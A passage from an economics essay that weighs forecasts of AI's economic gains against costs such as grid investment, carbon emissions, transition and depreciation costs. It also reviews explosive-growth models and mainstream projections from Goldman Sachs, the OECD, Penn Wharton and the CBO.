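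Grid companies risk building for demand that never comes. Data centres often ask for a larger connection than they first need, then increase their use gradually. But lines and power plants wear out far more slowly than chips, and electric cars or heat pumps may use the capacity if AI does not, so excess spending is easier to recover on the grid than on chips.

Spending too little on the grid can be costly as well. Bogmans and colleagues estimate that data centres would raise US electricity prices in 2030 by only 0.9 percent if supply could expand freely, but by 8.6 percent if wind and solar grew no faster than in the past five years and the grid received no extra investment. The grid limit matters more than the limit on wind and solar. Without the extra investment, data centres would take power from other users. Growth in energy-intensive manufacturing would fall by 0.3 percentage points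 a year, lowering GDP growth by 0.1 points. Over five years, the loss would reach about half a percent of GDP, several times the extra power bill. Bogmans and colleagues expect companies and governments to overcome many of these limits.

### Emissions to 2030

*Power Hungry* also compares AI's output gain with the damage from its emissions. Bogmans and colleagues used a model of the world economy with 25 regions and 36 industries. They raised productivity in the information technology industry until its demand for power matched forecasts in which US data centres use 606 TWh in 2030. As a result, world GDP in the model grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster.

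The estimated gain is not an independent forecast of what AI can do. The method counts a gain even if companies build data centres that turn out to be of little use, and it misses any benefit that AI brings without using more power.

Under current energy policies, the larger information technology industry and its effects on the rest of the economy add 1.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2025 and 2030, or 1.3 billion with more support for renewable power. Bogmans and colleagues value the damage at $39 a tonne, the median of more than 1,800 published estimates of the social cost of carbon. That cost is the present value of all the harm one more tonne will do. The total damage is $51 billion to $66 billion, or 1.3 to 1.7 percent of the AI-driven increase in world GDP.

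These percentages imply an increase of about $3.9 trillion, which is roughly the gain in 2030 alone. The damage would be an even smaller share of the combined gains through 2030.

### AI in a climate-economy model

Ye and colleagues looked much further ahead. They started from DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of later production. A hypothetical planner decides how much the world consumes, invests and spends on cutting emissions.

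Ye and colleagues added an AI industry with its own capital and workers. Its output speeds up TFP growth:

TFP growth = growth without extra AI + θ × (extra AI output) × A^−β

A is the level of TFP, and θ sets the strength of the effect. β is positive, which means ideas get harder to find and each further advance takes more AI. AI also automates tasks, which raises capital's share of income.

Emissions depend on the amount of capital in use:

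emissions = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

K is ordinary capital and K_AI is AI capital. AI capital causes more emissions per dollar (σ_AI) than ordinary capital does (σ). AI also helps to eliminate a share Ω of emissions, up to 10 percent, for instance by running buildings and power grids more efficiently. The planner can cut emissions further at a cost.

In the original model, warming of T°C destroys 0.3467 × T² percent of output, or about 3.1 percent at 3°C. AI reduces this damage through adaptation, including better forecasts of floods and storms. It is assumed to prevent about a fifth of the damage by 2050, but there is little direct evidence for this.

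In the model's computer-like case, AI adds about as much to growth as earlier information technology did. Output per person is 4 percent higher than without AI by mid-century and 14 percent higher by 2100. In the industrial-revolution case, annual growth in output per person reaches 4.1 percent in 2100, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. AI adds to emissions in both cases if climate policy is weak.

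| Billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, weak policy | Computer-like | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by a larger economy | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Added by computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Removed with AI's help | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| With AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming in 2100 (3.4°C without AI) | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

To measure the damage from extra warming, Ye and colleagues first ran the model with AI's benefits but without that warming. They then compared consumption in that run with consumption in each policy scenario, and expressed the differences as a permanent percentage of consumption without AI. AI's full gain is 7.6 percent in the computer-like case and 87 percent in the industrial-revolution case.

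| Climate policy | Loss, computer-like | Share of gain | Loss, industrial revolution | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.59% | 20.8% | 23.24% | 26.7% |
| Optimal carbon tax | 0.28% | 3.6% | 0.99% | 1.1% |
| Warming limited to 2°C | 0.81% | 10.6% | 2.60% | 3.0% |

Even with weak policy, people keep most of the gain. The optimal tax reduces the loss most in the industrial-revolution case because a world that rich can afford to eliminate its net emissions by 2100. The two rows are not fully comparable because, according to the paper's description of its method, the loss under the tax includes only damage from AI's extra warming, while the loss under the 2°C limit also includes the cost of cutting emissions.

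Climate policy also makes AI a better investment in the model, because a less damaged economy benefits more from AI. In the industrial-revolution case, the planner invests 5.1 percent of output in AI in 2100 under weak policy and 12.7 percent under the 2°C limit.

### Why the estimates differ

As a share of AI's gains, the weak-policy losses are more than ten times the IMF's estimate. One reason is that the IMF paper, *Power Hungry*, counts the lasting harm from emissions up to 2030 but none from later emissions. In DICE, AI capital and the economy keep growing, and each further fraction of a degree does more damage than the last. Another 0.1°C of warming reduces output by about 0.11 percent when the world is 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, and by 0.24 percent when it is 3.4°C warmer.

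But even that 0.24 percent is only about 2 percent of the gain in the computer-like case, where AI adds 14 percent to output by 2100. This share is close to the IMF's figure, although the warming figures are too heavily rounded to make it precise. Much of the 20.8 percent must come from later centuries, when warming peaks at 6.4°C with AI and 5.4°C without it.

The benchmark may explain some of the rest. Ye and colleagues report the same gain from AI under all three policies, which suggests that they used the same ideal world for each, apparently with the temperatures of a no-AI world under optimal policy. That world warms by 2.6°C by 2100, while weak policy leads to 3.4°C without AI and 3.5°C with computer-like AI. If that is the comparison, the 20.8 percent includes a good deal of damage that weak policy would cause without AI. The estimates under the optimal tax do not have this problem.

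Both studies count emissions from a larger economy against AI, but these have little time to build up by 2030. In the computer-like case, they make up more than half of the emissions AI adds in 2100, before subtracting those it helps cut. To be consistent, a forecaster who credits AI with the extra output should also count the pollution from producing it. The amount to count is less certain. Ye and colleagues assume that all ordinary capital pollutes equally, whereas the IEA expects AI to bring growth mainly in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, where output needs less energy. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth raises world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent in 2035.

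The assumed harm from warming matters even more. With two other published damage functions, the climate loss under weak policy in the computer-like case ranges from 5 to 106 percent of the gain from AI. The more severe function gives a social cost of carbon of $599 a tonne in 2025, even under optimal policy. At that price, the 1.7 billion tonnes in the IMF's estimate would do about $1 trillion of damage, or 26 percent of the IMF's estimated GDP gain.

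The weak-policy baseline, in which annual emissions rise to 61.8 billion tonnes by 2100 without AI, already looks too pessimistic. In its latest outlook, the International Energy Agency finds that emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief (Evans, 2026). But the agency still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century, so policy is well short of meeting the 2°C limit.

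### Cleaner power and help from AI

Ye and colleagues tested how their assumptions about the carbon intensity of computing and AI's help in cutting emissions affect warming and the carbon price, but not how they affect the share of AI's gain that climate costs offset. Their emissions figures allow a rough test of the effect on that share, if everything else in the model stays the same.

| Computer-like case, weak policy | CO2 that AI adds in 2100 (billion tonnes) |
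|---|---|
| Published assumptions | 14.4 |
| AI eliminates no emissions | 22.7 |
| AI eliminates 20% of emissions instead of about 10% | 5.8 |
| Computing causes no emissions | 5.5 |
| Computing causes no emissions and AI eliminates 20% | −2.1 |

Either change alone removes about three fifths of the addition, and both together make AI a net benefit to the climate. In the industrial-revolution case, clean computing would cut the addition from 49.3 to about 13 billion tonnes, but a larger economy would still pollute more. Ye and colleagues calculate that to cancel its own emissions, AI would have to reduce the whole economy's carbon intensity by about 28 percent in the computer-like case and 90 percent in the industrial-revolution case.

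Power is getting cleaner. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewables and nuclear will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030. According to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026), the agency also expects emissions from power generation to stay level until then while demand grows by 3.6 percent a year, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 3.5 percent a year. Ye and colleagues already assume that computing gets cleaner faster than the rest of the economy until 2050. On-site gas plants could slow this shift.

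The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035. If each tonne does $39 of damage, the IMF's figure, the total would be $14 billion a year, less than the data centres would pay for power. At $599 a tonne, it would be $210 billion a year.

How much AI will help cut emissions is harder to predict. Ye and colleagues assume that AI cuts emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between an IEA estimate of 1.4 billion and higher estimates by the economist Nicholas Stern and co-authors. Even the IEA's estimate is four times the emissions it expects from data centres. But that estimate assumes that firms widely adopt known uses of AI, and the IEA finds that energy companies lack the digital skills to do so. Ye and colleagues also assume that these cuts cost nothing beyond the AI itself, although a factory that uses AI to save energy may need new sensors and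 controls.

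## Whether one-off costs matter over a long horizon

Many of the costs of AI arise while firms and workers are changing over to it. A firm that has rewritten its procedures and retrained its staff can stop paying for the changeover, and most dismissed workers eventually find other jobs. A forecaster accused of ignoring such costs can reply that the costs end while the gains continue, so over several decades the costs become a small part of the total.

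The argument that one-off costs matter little over a long horizon assumes that the transition happens only once, that the gain is permanent, and that later years are given enough weight for their gains to exceed the early losses. It also adds together the gains and losses of different people.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that switching to AI costs 2 percent of GDP a year for ten years, and that over the same period the gain rises evenly to 7 percent of GDP, where it stays permanently. These figures are illustrative, although 7 percent is close to the TFP gain that Aghion and Bunel forecast, and Acemoglu's forecast is about a tenth of that.

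Economists discount later years because people usually value a sum less the longer they have to wait for it. Because costs and gains here are both shares of a growing GDP, only the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate matters. If that difference is 3 percent, 1 percent of GDP in ten years' time is worth 0.74 percent today. Discounted this way, the costs add up to 2 × (1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + … + 1/1.03¹⁰), or 17.1 percent of one year's GDP. The larger gain is worth 31.4 percent in the first ten years and 173.6 percent after that.

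| Years counted | Value of a 7% gain | Share taken by costs | Value of a 0.7% gain | Share taken by costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 31.4 | 54% | 3.1 | 544% |
| First 20 | 75.8 | 23% | 7.6 | 225% |
| First 30 | 108.9 | 16% | 10.9 | 157% |
| All future years | 205.0 | 8% | 20.5 | 83% |

The values are percentages of one year's GDP. The reply that one-off costs matter little over a long horizon holds for the larger gain if the forecast extends far enough. Half of that gain's value arrives after year 28, and most forecasts cover only ten years. The reply is weak for the smaller gain, which takes about 65 years to repay the costs.

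The comparison overstates the costs a little for the smaller gain, since firms that expected so little from AI would be unlikely to spend 2 percent of GDP on it for a decade. If the costs were also a tenth as large, they would again take 8 percent of the gain. The ratio of costs to gains is what matters, and readers can't calculate it from a forecast that leaves out the costs.

The discount rate matters nearly as much. If it is 5 percentage points above the growth rate, the costs equal 14 percent of the larger gain and exceed the smaller gain by a third. If it is 1 point above, they equal 3 percent of the larger gain and 28 percent of the smaller.

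A ten-year forecast can also make the costs look unimportant by reporting only its last year. In the example, the costs add up to more than half of the gain over the whole decade, but in year ten they are 2 percent of GDP and about to disappear, while the gain is 7 percent.

### Costs that recur

The reply does not apply to costs that continue for as long as firms use AI, such as the depreciation of chips and the electricity for data centres, both of which grow with the amount of computing. If such costs take a quarter of the gain every year, they take a quarter of the total over any horizon. In the example with the larger gain, they would take less than half as large a share of the gain as the one-off costs in the first decade, but three times as large a share over all future years. A forecaster with a long horizon therefore has more reason to subtract depreciation and less reason to subtract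 retraining costs.

Emissions are worse than a recurring cost in one respect, because some of the damage comes long after the benefit. When a data centre closes, it stops buying electricity, but the carbon dioxide already emitted to power it keeps warming the planet.

Costs that look temporary can also recur. Suppose AI changes so often that firms have to spend 2 percent of GDP on changeovers every year, indefinitely, just to keep the 7 percent gain they already have. The costs are then worth 66.7 percent of one year's GDP instead of 17.1 percent, and they offset about a third of the gain.

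Later changeovers may bring new gains. If each decade's changeover adds another 7 percent, costs take up 8 percent of each gain, as they did the first time, and the reply still holds. If each adds only half as much as the one before for the same cost, costs take up 8 percent of the first gain, 17 percent of the second, 33 percent of the third and 67 percent of the fourth, and the fifth changeover costs more than it will ever return. Firms may still go through with it, because a firm that falls behind its competitors loses customers even when the industry as a whole gains little.

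### Gains that fade or widen

Whether the gain is permanent depends on what would have happened without AI. If engineers would have found other ways to save the same labour by 2050, AI only brought the saving forward, and the gain ends by then. If the 7 percent gain instead shrinks by a twentieth each year after year ten, the one-off costs offset 18 percent of the total gain over all future years, compared with 8 percent if the gain is permanent.

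History gives some reason to expect the opposite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), economists at Stanford, studied past automation in important American industries and found that, within a given task, the productivity of machines grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They conclude that the main benefit of automation comes from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. A task that a machine takes over may therefore keep getting cheaper for decades. If the gain in the example grew by 1 percent a year relative to GDP after year ten, the costs would offset only 6 percent of it.

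### People who pay and do not collect

Adding up costs and gains across decades treats them as if they belonged to one person who lives forever. A worker who loses her job at 45 may live another forty years. If everyone's income rose in line with the larger gain, a permanent 7 percent, her share over those years would be worth 1.3 years of income. That is slightly less than the 1.4 years of earnings that men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost after a mass layoff in good times, so it would not quite make up a loss of that size. If she died at 65, her share would be worth less than ten months' income. With the smaller gain, forty years would bring her about seven weeks' income.

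Assuming an even division is generous. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Much of the rest of a long-run gain goes to people who are now children or not yet born, who bear none of the cost of the changeover. Economists can reasonably think that these people's gain justifies the cost, but they still have to say that it falls on others, because a single present value does not show this.

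### Forecasts of explosive growth

One-off costs look smallest beside forecasts of very fast growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* puts it at 30 percent or more. If output kept growing faster than the discount rate, the present value of the gains would have no limit, and any temporary cost would be negligible by comparison. The disagreement is then about whether such growth will happen and how much investment it would require.

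*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. Ordinary economies can't grow this fast, partly because they can build machines much faster than they can raise and educate workers. Each extra machine is less useful without more people to work with it. An AI system that could replace a worker in any job would remove that limit, because firms could use their profits to build more AI workers.

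Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways AI could lead to growth. If AI also does research, doubling the economy's machines and AI workers improves technology too, so output more than doubles. Even without better technology, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. A burst of automation could also raise output a great deal within a few years, after which growth would slow again.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies to the first of these arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an estimate of how much technology improves when an economy puts more effort into research. The reply objects that nobody should expect this estimate to hold if AI multiplied the number of researchers many times over. It adds that growing returns in one business need not mean growing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria may get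 more efficient the more it bakes, but people eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help with those.

These objections do not touch the second argument, which holds technology constant and has only ordinary returns to scale. Its result can be written as a simple relation:

growth + depreciation ∝ share of output saved ÷ (cost of an AI worker)^0.7

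Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computing and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that cost, output grows by 30 percent a year if the economy invests about 20 percent of it. Many countries already invest that much, so the forgone consumption looks modest.

But the calculation assumes that depreciation is far below 30 percent a year. If the computers that run AI workers depreciate by 30 percent a year and other capital by 5 percent, an economy in the same model that invests 20 percent of its output grows by about 10 percent a year instead of 30. To grow by 30 percent, it has to invest about 34 percent of its output. Cheaper computing would restore the lost growth, so this result doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it shows that leaving out a recurring cost can make a forecast of this kind badly wrong.

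Erdil and Besiroglu also weigh nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for things made by other people, and find none of them decisive. They think many of the objections lack numbers. A critic who cites scarce land, for instance, has to show that it would stop growth at 5 percent and not at 50. They take regulation more seriously because governments could keep AI out of much of the economy, though they think this would require lasting global cooperation. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, and warn against much confidence in that figure.

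### How much GATE invests

*GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation model, accounts more fully for the cost of such growth. In the model, the world spends money on chips and research into better chips and software. More computing power allows training AI systems that can do more tasks and running more copies of them. These copies add to the workforce and raise output, part of which pays for more computing.

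In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among five uses: consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the division that gives a typical household the greatest lifetime wellbeing from consumption, with later years discounted. Investment is therefore a cost, worthwhile only if it raises consumption later. In this sense GATE is a model of net gains. Its best-known results, however, are growth rates of gross world output, which includes investment.

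GATE's growth rates are also gross of adjustment costs. In the standard model of a firm, disruption reduces output. GATE's designers instead treat it as a higher price for new equipment, so it uses up output without lowering the total. With the default settings in Epoch AI's documentation, the cost of each dollar's worth of new chips is:

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

where x is the year's new chips as a share of the existing stock. At low x the cost is close to a dollar. Chips in the model fail at a rate of 30 percent a year, and just replacing them (x = 0.3) costs $2.30 per dollar's worth. Adding as many chips in a year as the world already has (x = 1) costs $10. Nine tenths of that spending pays for the hurry.

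GATE's planner still invests quickly. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that with default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. It spends this much before the benefits arrive because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value.

How far consumption falls at first depends on how much other investment the planner cuts. Suppose the world normally consumes 75 percent of its output and invests 25 percent. AI spending of 24 percent of output could replace nearly all other investment and leave consumption unchanged, but roads and factories would decay. If other investment continued as before, consumption would fall by about a third, to 51 percent of output. Epoch AI describes a large shift away from conventional capital, so the initial fall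 in the model is somewhere between these two cases.

If output then grew by 20 percent a year, consumption would recover from even the larger drop in about two and a half years, returning to its old path of 3 percent annual growth. Without such growth, the spending would be ruinous. In the worked comparison, ten years of costs at 24 percent of GDP would use up almost all of a permanent 7 percent gain. A one-off cost is small in a forecast of explosive growth because the growth is so large, so any doubt about the growth also applies to the claim that the cost is small.

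The investment is also not really a one-off cost, because chips have to be replaced. Once the stock of chips is growing by only 3 percent a year, about nine tenths of new chips replace ones that have failed. The surviving chips also lose value because new ones do more computing per dollar, with the improvement at first running at 27.5 percent a year. Together, failure and obsolescence reduce the stock's value by about 45 percent a year, so NDP in GATE would grow more slowly than gross output while the stock was building up.

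Actual capital spending on AI is far lower, approaching $1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch AI. Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the result. They also assumed that investors are unsure how much AI can automate. Together, the two changes still left the model's investment at about 15 percent of output. They list other possible reasons, from future taxes and regulation to the cost of robots, but admit that they can't identify the main one. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good evidence that the model leaves out something investors can see.

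The growth results need similar care. With default settings, growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, even with uncertain investors, incomplete rewards for research and workers who cannot change tasks.

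The early burst comes from a rise in the level of output, not a lasting change in growth. Tasks in GATE depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. Under the default settings, even an unlimited supply of AI workers for 30 percent of tasks would raise the effective workforce to at most 2.5 times its former size, and that requires everyone displaced to move immediately to the remaining tasks. A gain of that size equals five years of growth at 20 percent a year, and growth continues only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

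### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept most of this theory but dispute the timing. They show that an ordinary textbook model with plausible-looking numbers can produce a growth explosion, and they expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very rapidly. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast.

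One suggestion is to consider how rich people will be before considering growth rates. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which would already be remarkable. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

For double-digit growth to arrive soon, Moll and Imas argue, five assumptions all have to hold:

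1. Firms automate quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI has automated.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

GATE is most optimistic about the first. Its automated share counts tasks that AI can do, whether or not anyone has reorganised a workplace to let it. Firms that have bought AI subscriptions but changed little else are far from automating all those tasks.

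The second can fail even if automation succeeds completely. Suppose AI makes half of everything people buy free and leaves the other half as costly as before. People who want the two halves in fixed proportions can then have twice as much of both. This doubling happens only once, and spread over fifteen years it adds about 4.7 percent a year. Moll and Imas expect people to keep paying for messy jobs that AI cannot fully take over, for services in which the human relationship is part of the product, and for things that need scarce physical inputs.

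The third concerns income as well as production. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier essay on the same site, asks who will buy the output if automation makes wages collapse, and whether firms that foresee weak demand will keep investing. The problem cannot arise in GATE, because the planner acts for a single typical household that receives all the income. In a real economy, demand would hold up only if owners spent or invested what workers no longer earned. They would have to do so on a vast scale, without expecting many consumers to buy what their investment eventually produced.

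The fourth assumption adds a cost that the other models omit. A serious attack on banks or power grids would destroy output directly, and firms that feared one would adopt AI more slowly.

The fifth assumption seems less necessary than the others. GATE and the second argument of Erdil and Besiroglu both produce explosive growth without technological progress outside AI, so the failure of this assumption alone would not settle the question. The other four are hard to satisfy together. If each independently had a 60 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 13 percent of the time. They are probably related, though, because fast automation would also speed up research and investment, and that raises the odds somewhat.

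Moll and Imas differ from Erdil and Besiroglu more in tone than in substance. An economist could give even odds to explosive growth by 2100 and still expect none before 2040. Some optimistic assumptions also produce growth well short of explosive. In simulations by RAND, an American research organisation, growth averages 3.8 percentage points a year higher with AI that can fully replace workers than with AI that only assists them. RAND presents this as an upper bound on the benefits because it assumes that such systems are safe and that people deploy them successfully.

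The forecaster's reply that one-off costs matter little over a long horizon is fairly strong at Moll and Imas's baseline. Annual growth of 4.5 percent instead of 2 percent for fifteen years would leave GDP about 44 percent higher. If that gain lasted, changeover costs of 2 percent of GDP for ten years would offset between 1 and 2 percent of its value, and costs five times as large would offset less than a tenth. A longer horizon would not reduce the share of the gain lost to recurring costs.

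Moll has bet on the slower path. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Each side would break even on average if the chance of this were 20 percent. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which total GDP grows by 15.4 percent, would come close to that threshold. Because the bet is settled on GDP, domestic output used to build data centres would count towards the 15 percent as much as output that people consumed.

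## What current projections count and leave out

Some official and university forecasters now expect AI to produce an economic gain of 1 or 2 percent over a decade, and banks and consultancies have published larger figures. Most of these forecasters subtract only some of the costs of obtaining the gain. Costs that look negligible beside explosive growth can use up much of a gain of 1 or 2 percent.

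### Goldman Sachs and its revisions

The best-known estimate dates from March 2023. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs calculated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, starting once about half of businesses had adopted the technology. They thought it could eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs has since revised its forecasts.

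The bank's economists used data on more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could handle 13 of the 39 kinds of activity in them, up to a medium level of difficulty. The hardest tasks they allowed were about as difficult as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. They excluded jobs that are mainly outdoor or physical. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of American work. They then assumed that 7 percent of workers would lose their jobs and that most would find new ones in which they were only slightly less productive. Workers who kept their jobs would become more productive, in line with five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which mostly found an extra 2 to 3 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

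This calculation does not subtract the cost of the AI, the computers it runs on or their electricity. It includes some disruption, because the five studies measured productivity at firms that were adopting AI. It also includes a small deduction for displacement, since displaced workers' new jobs are slightly less productive. But job losses raise the estimate overall, because labour productivity rises when a firm does the same work with fewer people, even if those people stay unemployed. The gain would be 1.2 points a year with no job losses and 2.4 points with far more than the calculation assumes.

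The result does resemble past experience. US labour productivity growth rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year in the booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Those increases, like the historical figures that Aghion and Bunel used, are already net of disruption during the boom. If AI proves as important as those technologies, the missing deductions may not make the estimate too high.

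Hatzius and colleagues wrote of the "enormous economic potential of generative AI if it delivers on its promise", but considered the estimate too uncertain to include in the bank's growth forecasts.

Goldman added AI to those forecasts in October 2023, but in much smaller amounts. Advisor Perspectives (2023) reports an addition of 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. If the addition grows evenly, US GDP will be about 2 percent higher by the end of 2034 than it would have been without AI. In an article on the revision, Goldman Sachs says the productivity gains could raise world GDP by as much as 15 percent in the long run, provided that displaced workers find jobs and firms find the capital. It expects the "net effect" to be somewhat lower. The bank's earlier forecasts already assumed some technological progress, so adding all of AI's gain would count part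 of it twice, and underlying productivity growth has been slowing. Neither reason is a cost of obtaining AI, so this "net effect" does not subtract any of the costs considered here.

The bank's newer long-run figures are similar. In Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025), the economist Manuel Abecasis puts potential growth at 2.1 percent a year until 2029 and 2.3 percent in the early 2030s, and attributes some of the acceleration to AI. Potential growth describes an economy with normal employment, so it leaves out the temporary rise in unemployment that he also expects. According to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*, the bank estimates that rise at half a percentage point and expects labour productivity to be 15 percent higher once firms have fully adopted AI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman still expected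 AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers eventually, or roughly 11 million jobs.

Goldman Sachs also says that businesses will first have to invest heavily in equipment, digital systems and skills to achieve the gain. Its published figure for the gain does not subtract this spending.

### Consultancies and international bodies

The consultancies' best-known estimates are also out of date. PwC estimated in 2017 that AI could make world GDP up to 14 percent higher in 2030, and in 2025 it published a new estimate of up to 15 percentage points by 2035. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* came out in June 2023, before firms had AI agents to use. Cunningham lists the report's forecast as 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, which McKinsey expected to last until 2040. Both firms estimated what AI could add if businesses used it widely and well.

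The OECD published estimates for the G7 economies in 2025. According to Cunningham, its economists expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and up to 50 percent less in some of the others. They start from savings on single tasks, which they put at 30 percent in an earlier paper using the same method, then trace how cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in the next. Unlike simpler forecasts, theirs also subtracts the effect of spending shifting toward industries that AI does not speed up. If AI makes software cheap but leaves haircuts as slow as ever, haircuts take up a growing share of spending, and the economy's average productivity rises by less than a simple sum of the gains.

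In the OECD's earlier paper, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Extra capital accounts for the difference, which is about a third of the gain in labour productivity. Labour productivity is a gross measure, so the larger figures do not subtract the wear on that capital.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use Acemoglu's formula with nearly the same inputs and expect AI to bring Europe a total gain of about 1 percent over five years. They say they chose five years instead of ten because the formula does not capture the larger changes that AI may bring later. They calculate that regulation could reduce the gain by more than 30 percent if it halved AI's usefulness in the work it covers.

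A paper for the European Central Bank makes a rare allowance for missing complementary investment. It first estimates a gain of 3.5 percent over ten years for the euro area, then lowers it to 2.9 percent using two indexes of how well prepared each country is. This adjustment reduces the expected gain from AI where preparation is poor, but does not subtract what countries would have to spend to become better prepared.

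### The Penn Wharton estimate

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, produced the mainstream forecast with the longest horizon. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, expects AI to make US output 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Once firms have finished adopting AI, it still adds slightly under 0.04 points a year, because the industries that use it most also tend to grow faster and become a larger share of the economy.

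Arnon multiplies Acemoglu's four numbers by a fifth number, the share of worthwhile uses that firms have adopted so far. He puts the exposed share at 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's figure, mostly because he counts tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of, which Acemoglu leaves out. With 23 percent of exposed tasks worth automating, AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP, which Arnon expects to reach 15 percent within two decades. He also expects labour cost savings to rise from 25 to 40 percent.

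The 25 percent saving comes from seven studies that Arnon lists under cost savings, but none of the results he gives for them are costs. Most measure how much faster people worked or how many more tasks they completed. One study found that job applicants were 8 percent more likely to be hired if software had improved their CVs, which may be good for the applicants but does not show that anyone produced more or spent less. As in Acemoglu's forecast, only the profitable share reflects the price of AI.

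In Arnon's forecast, TFP and GDP rise by the same percentage, so he assumes that AI does not lead firms to install extra capital. Aghion and Bunel multiply a gain in TFP by about 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity, and the OECD's figures imply a similar ratio. The same multiplier would raise Arnon's gain for 2035 from 1.5 to about 2.3 percent of GDP. But the country would have to save to pay for the extra capital and then keep replacing it, so his lower figure may be too low as a forecast of GDP but close to the net gain.

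Arnon acknowledges that the estimate leaves out changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and any effect on innovation. He notes that quality could fall and that the effect on innovation could be positive or negative.

### Forecasts of the whole economy

Some forecasters predict GDP itself instead of calculating a separate gain from AI. Their forecasts should reflect every cost that lowers measured output, whether or not anyone lists it.

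The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, according to its January report (CBO, 2026). Its fuller February outlook (CBO, 2026) predicts faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. According to Third Way, a Washington think tank, the forecast adds 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. CBO also expects unemployment to fall from 4.6 percent in 2026 to 4.2 percent in 2032, so its forecast allows for few lasting job losses from AI. The 1 percent figure alone does not show which other costs CBO considered.

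Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to answer the questions. All four groups expected US GDP to grow by about 2.5 percent a year in the five years to 2030, compared with about 2 percent in typical forecasts by governments and banks. The economists also expected 2.5 percent annual growth in the five years to 2050. Karger and colleagues asked for total growth but not for growth without AI, so the half-point difference is only a rough guide to what respondents think AI will add.

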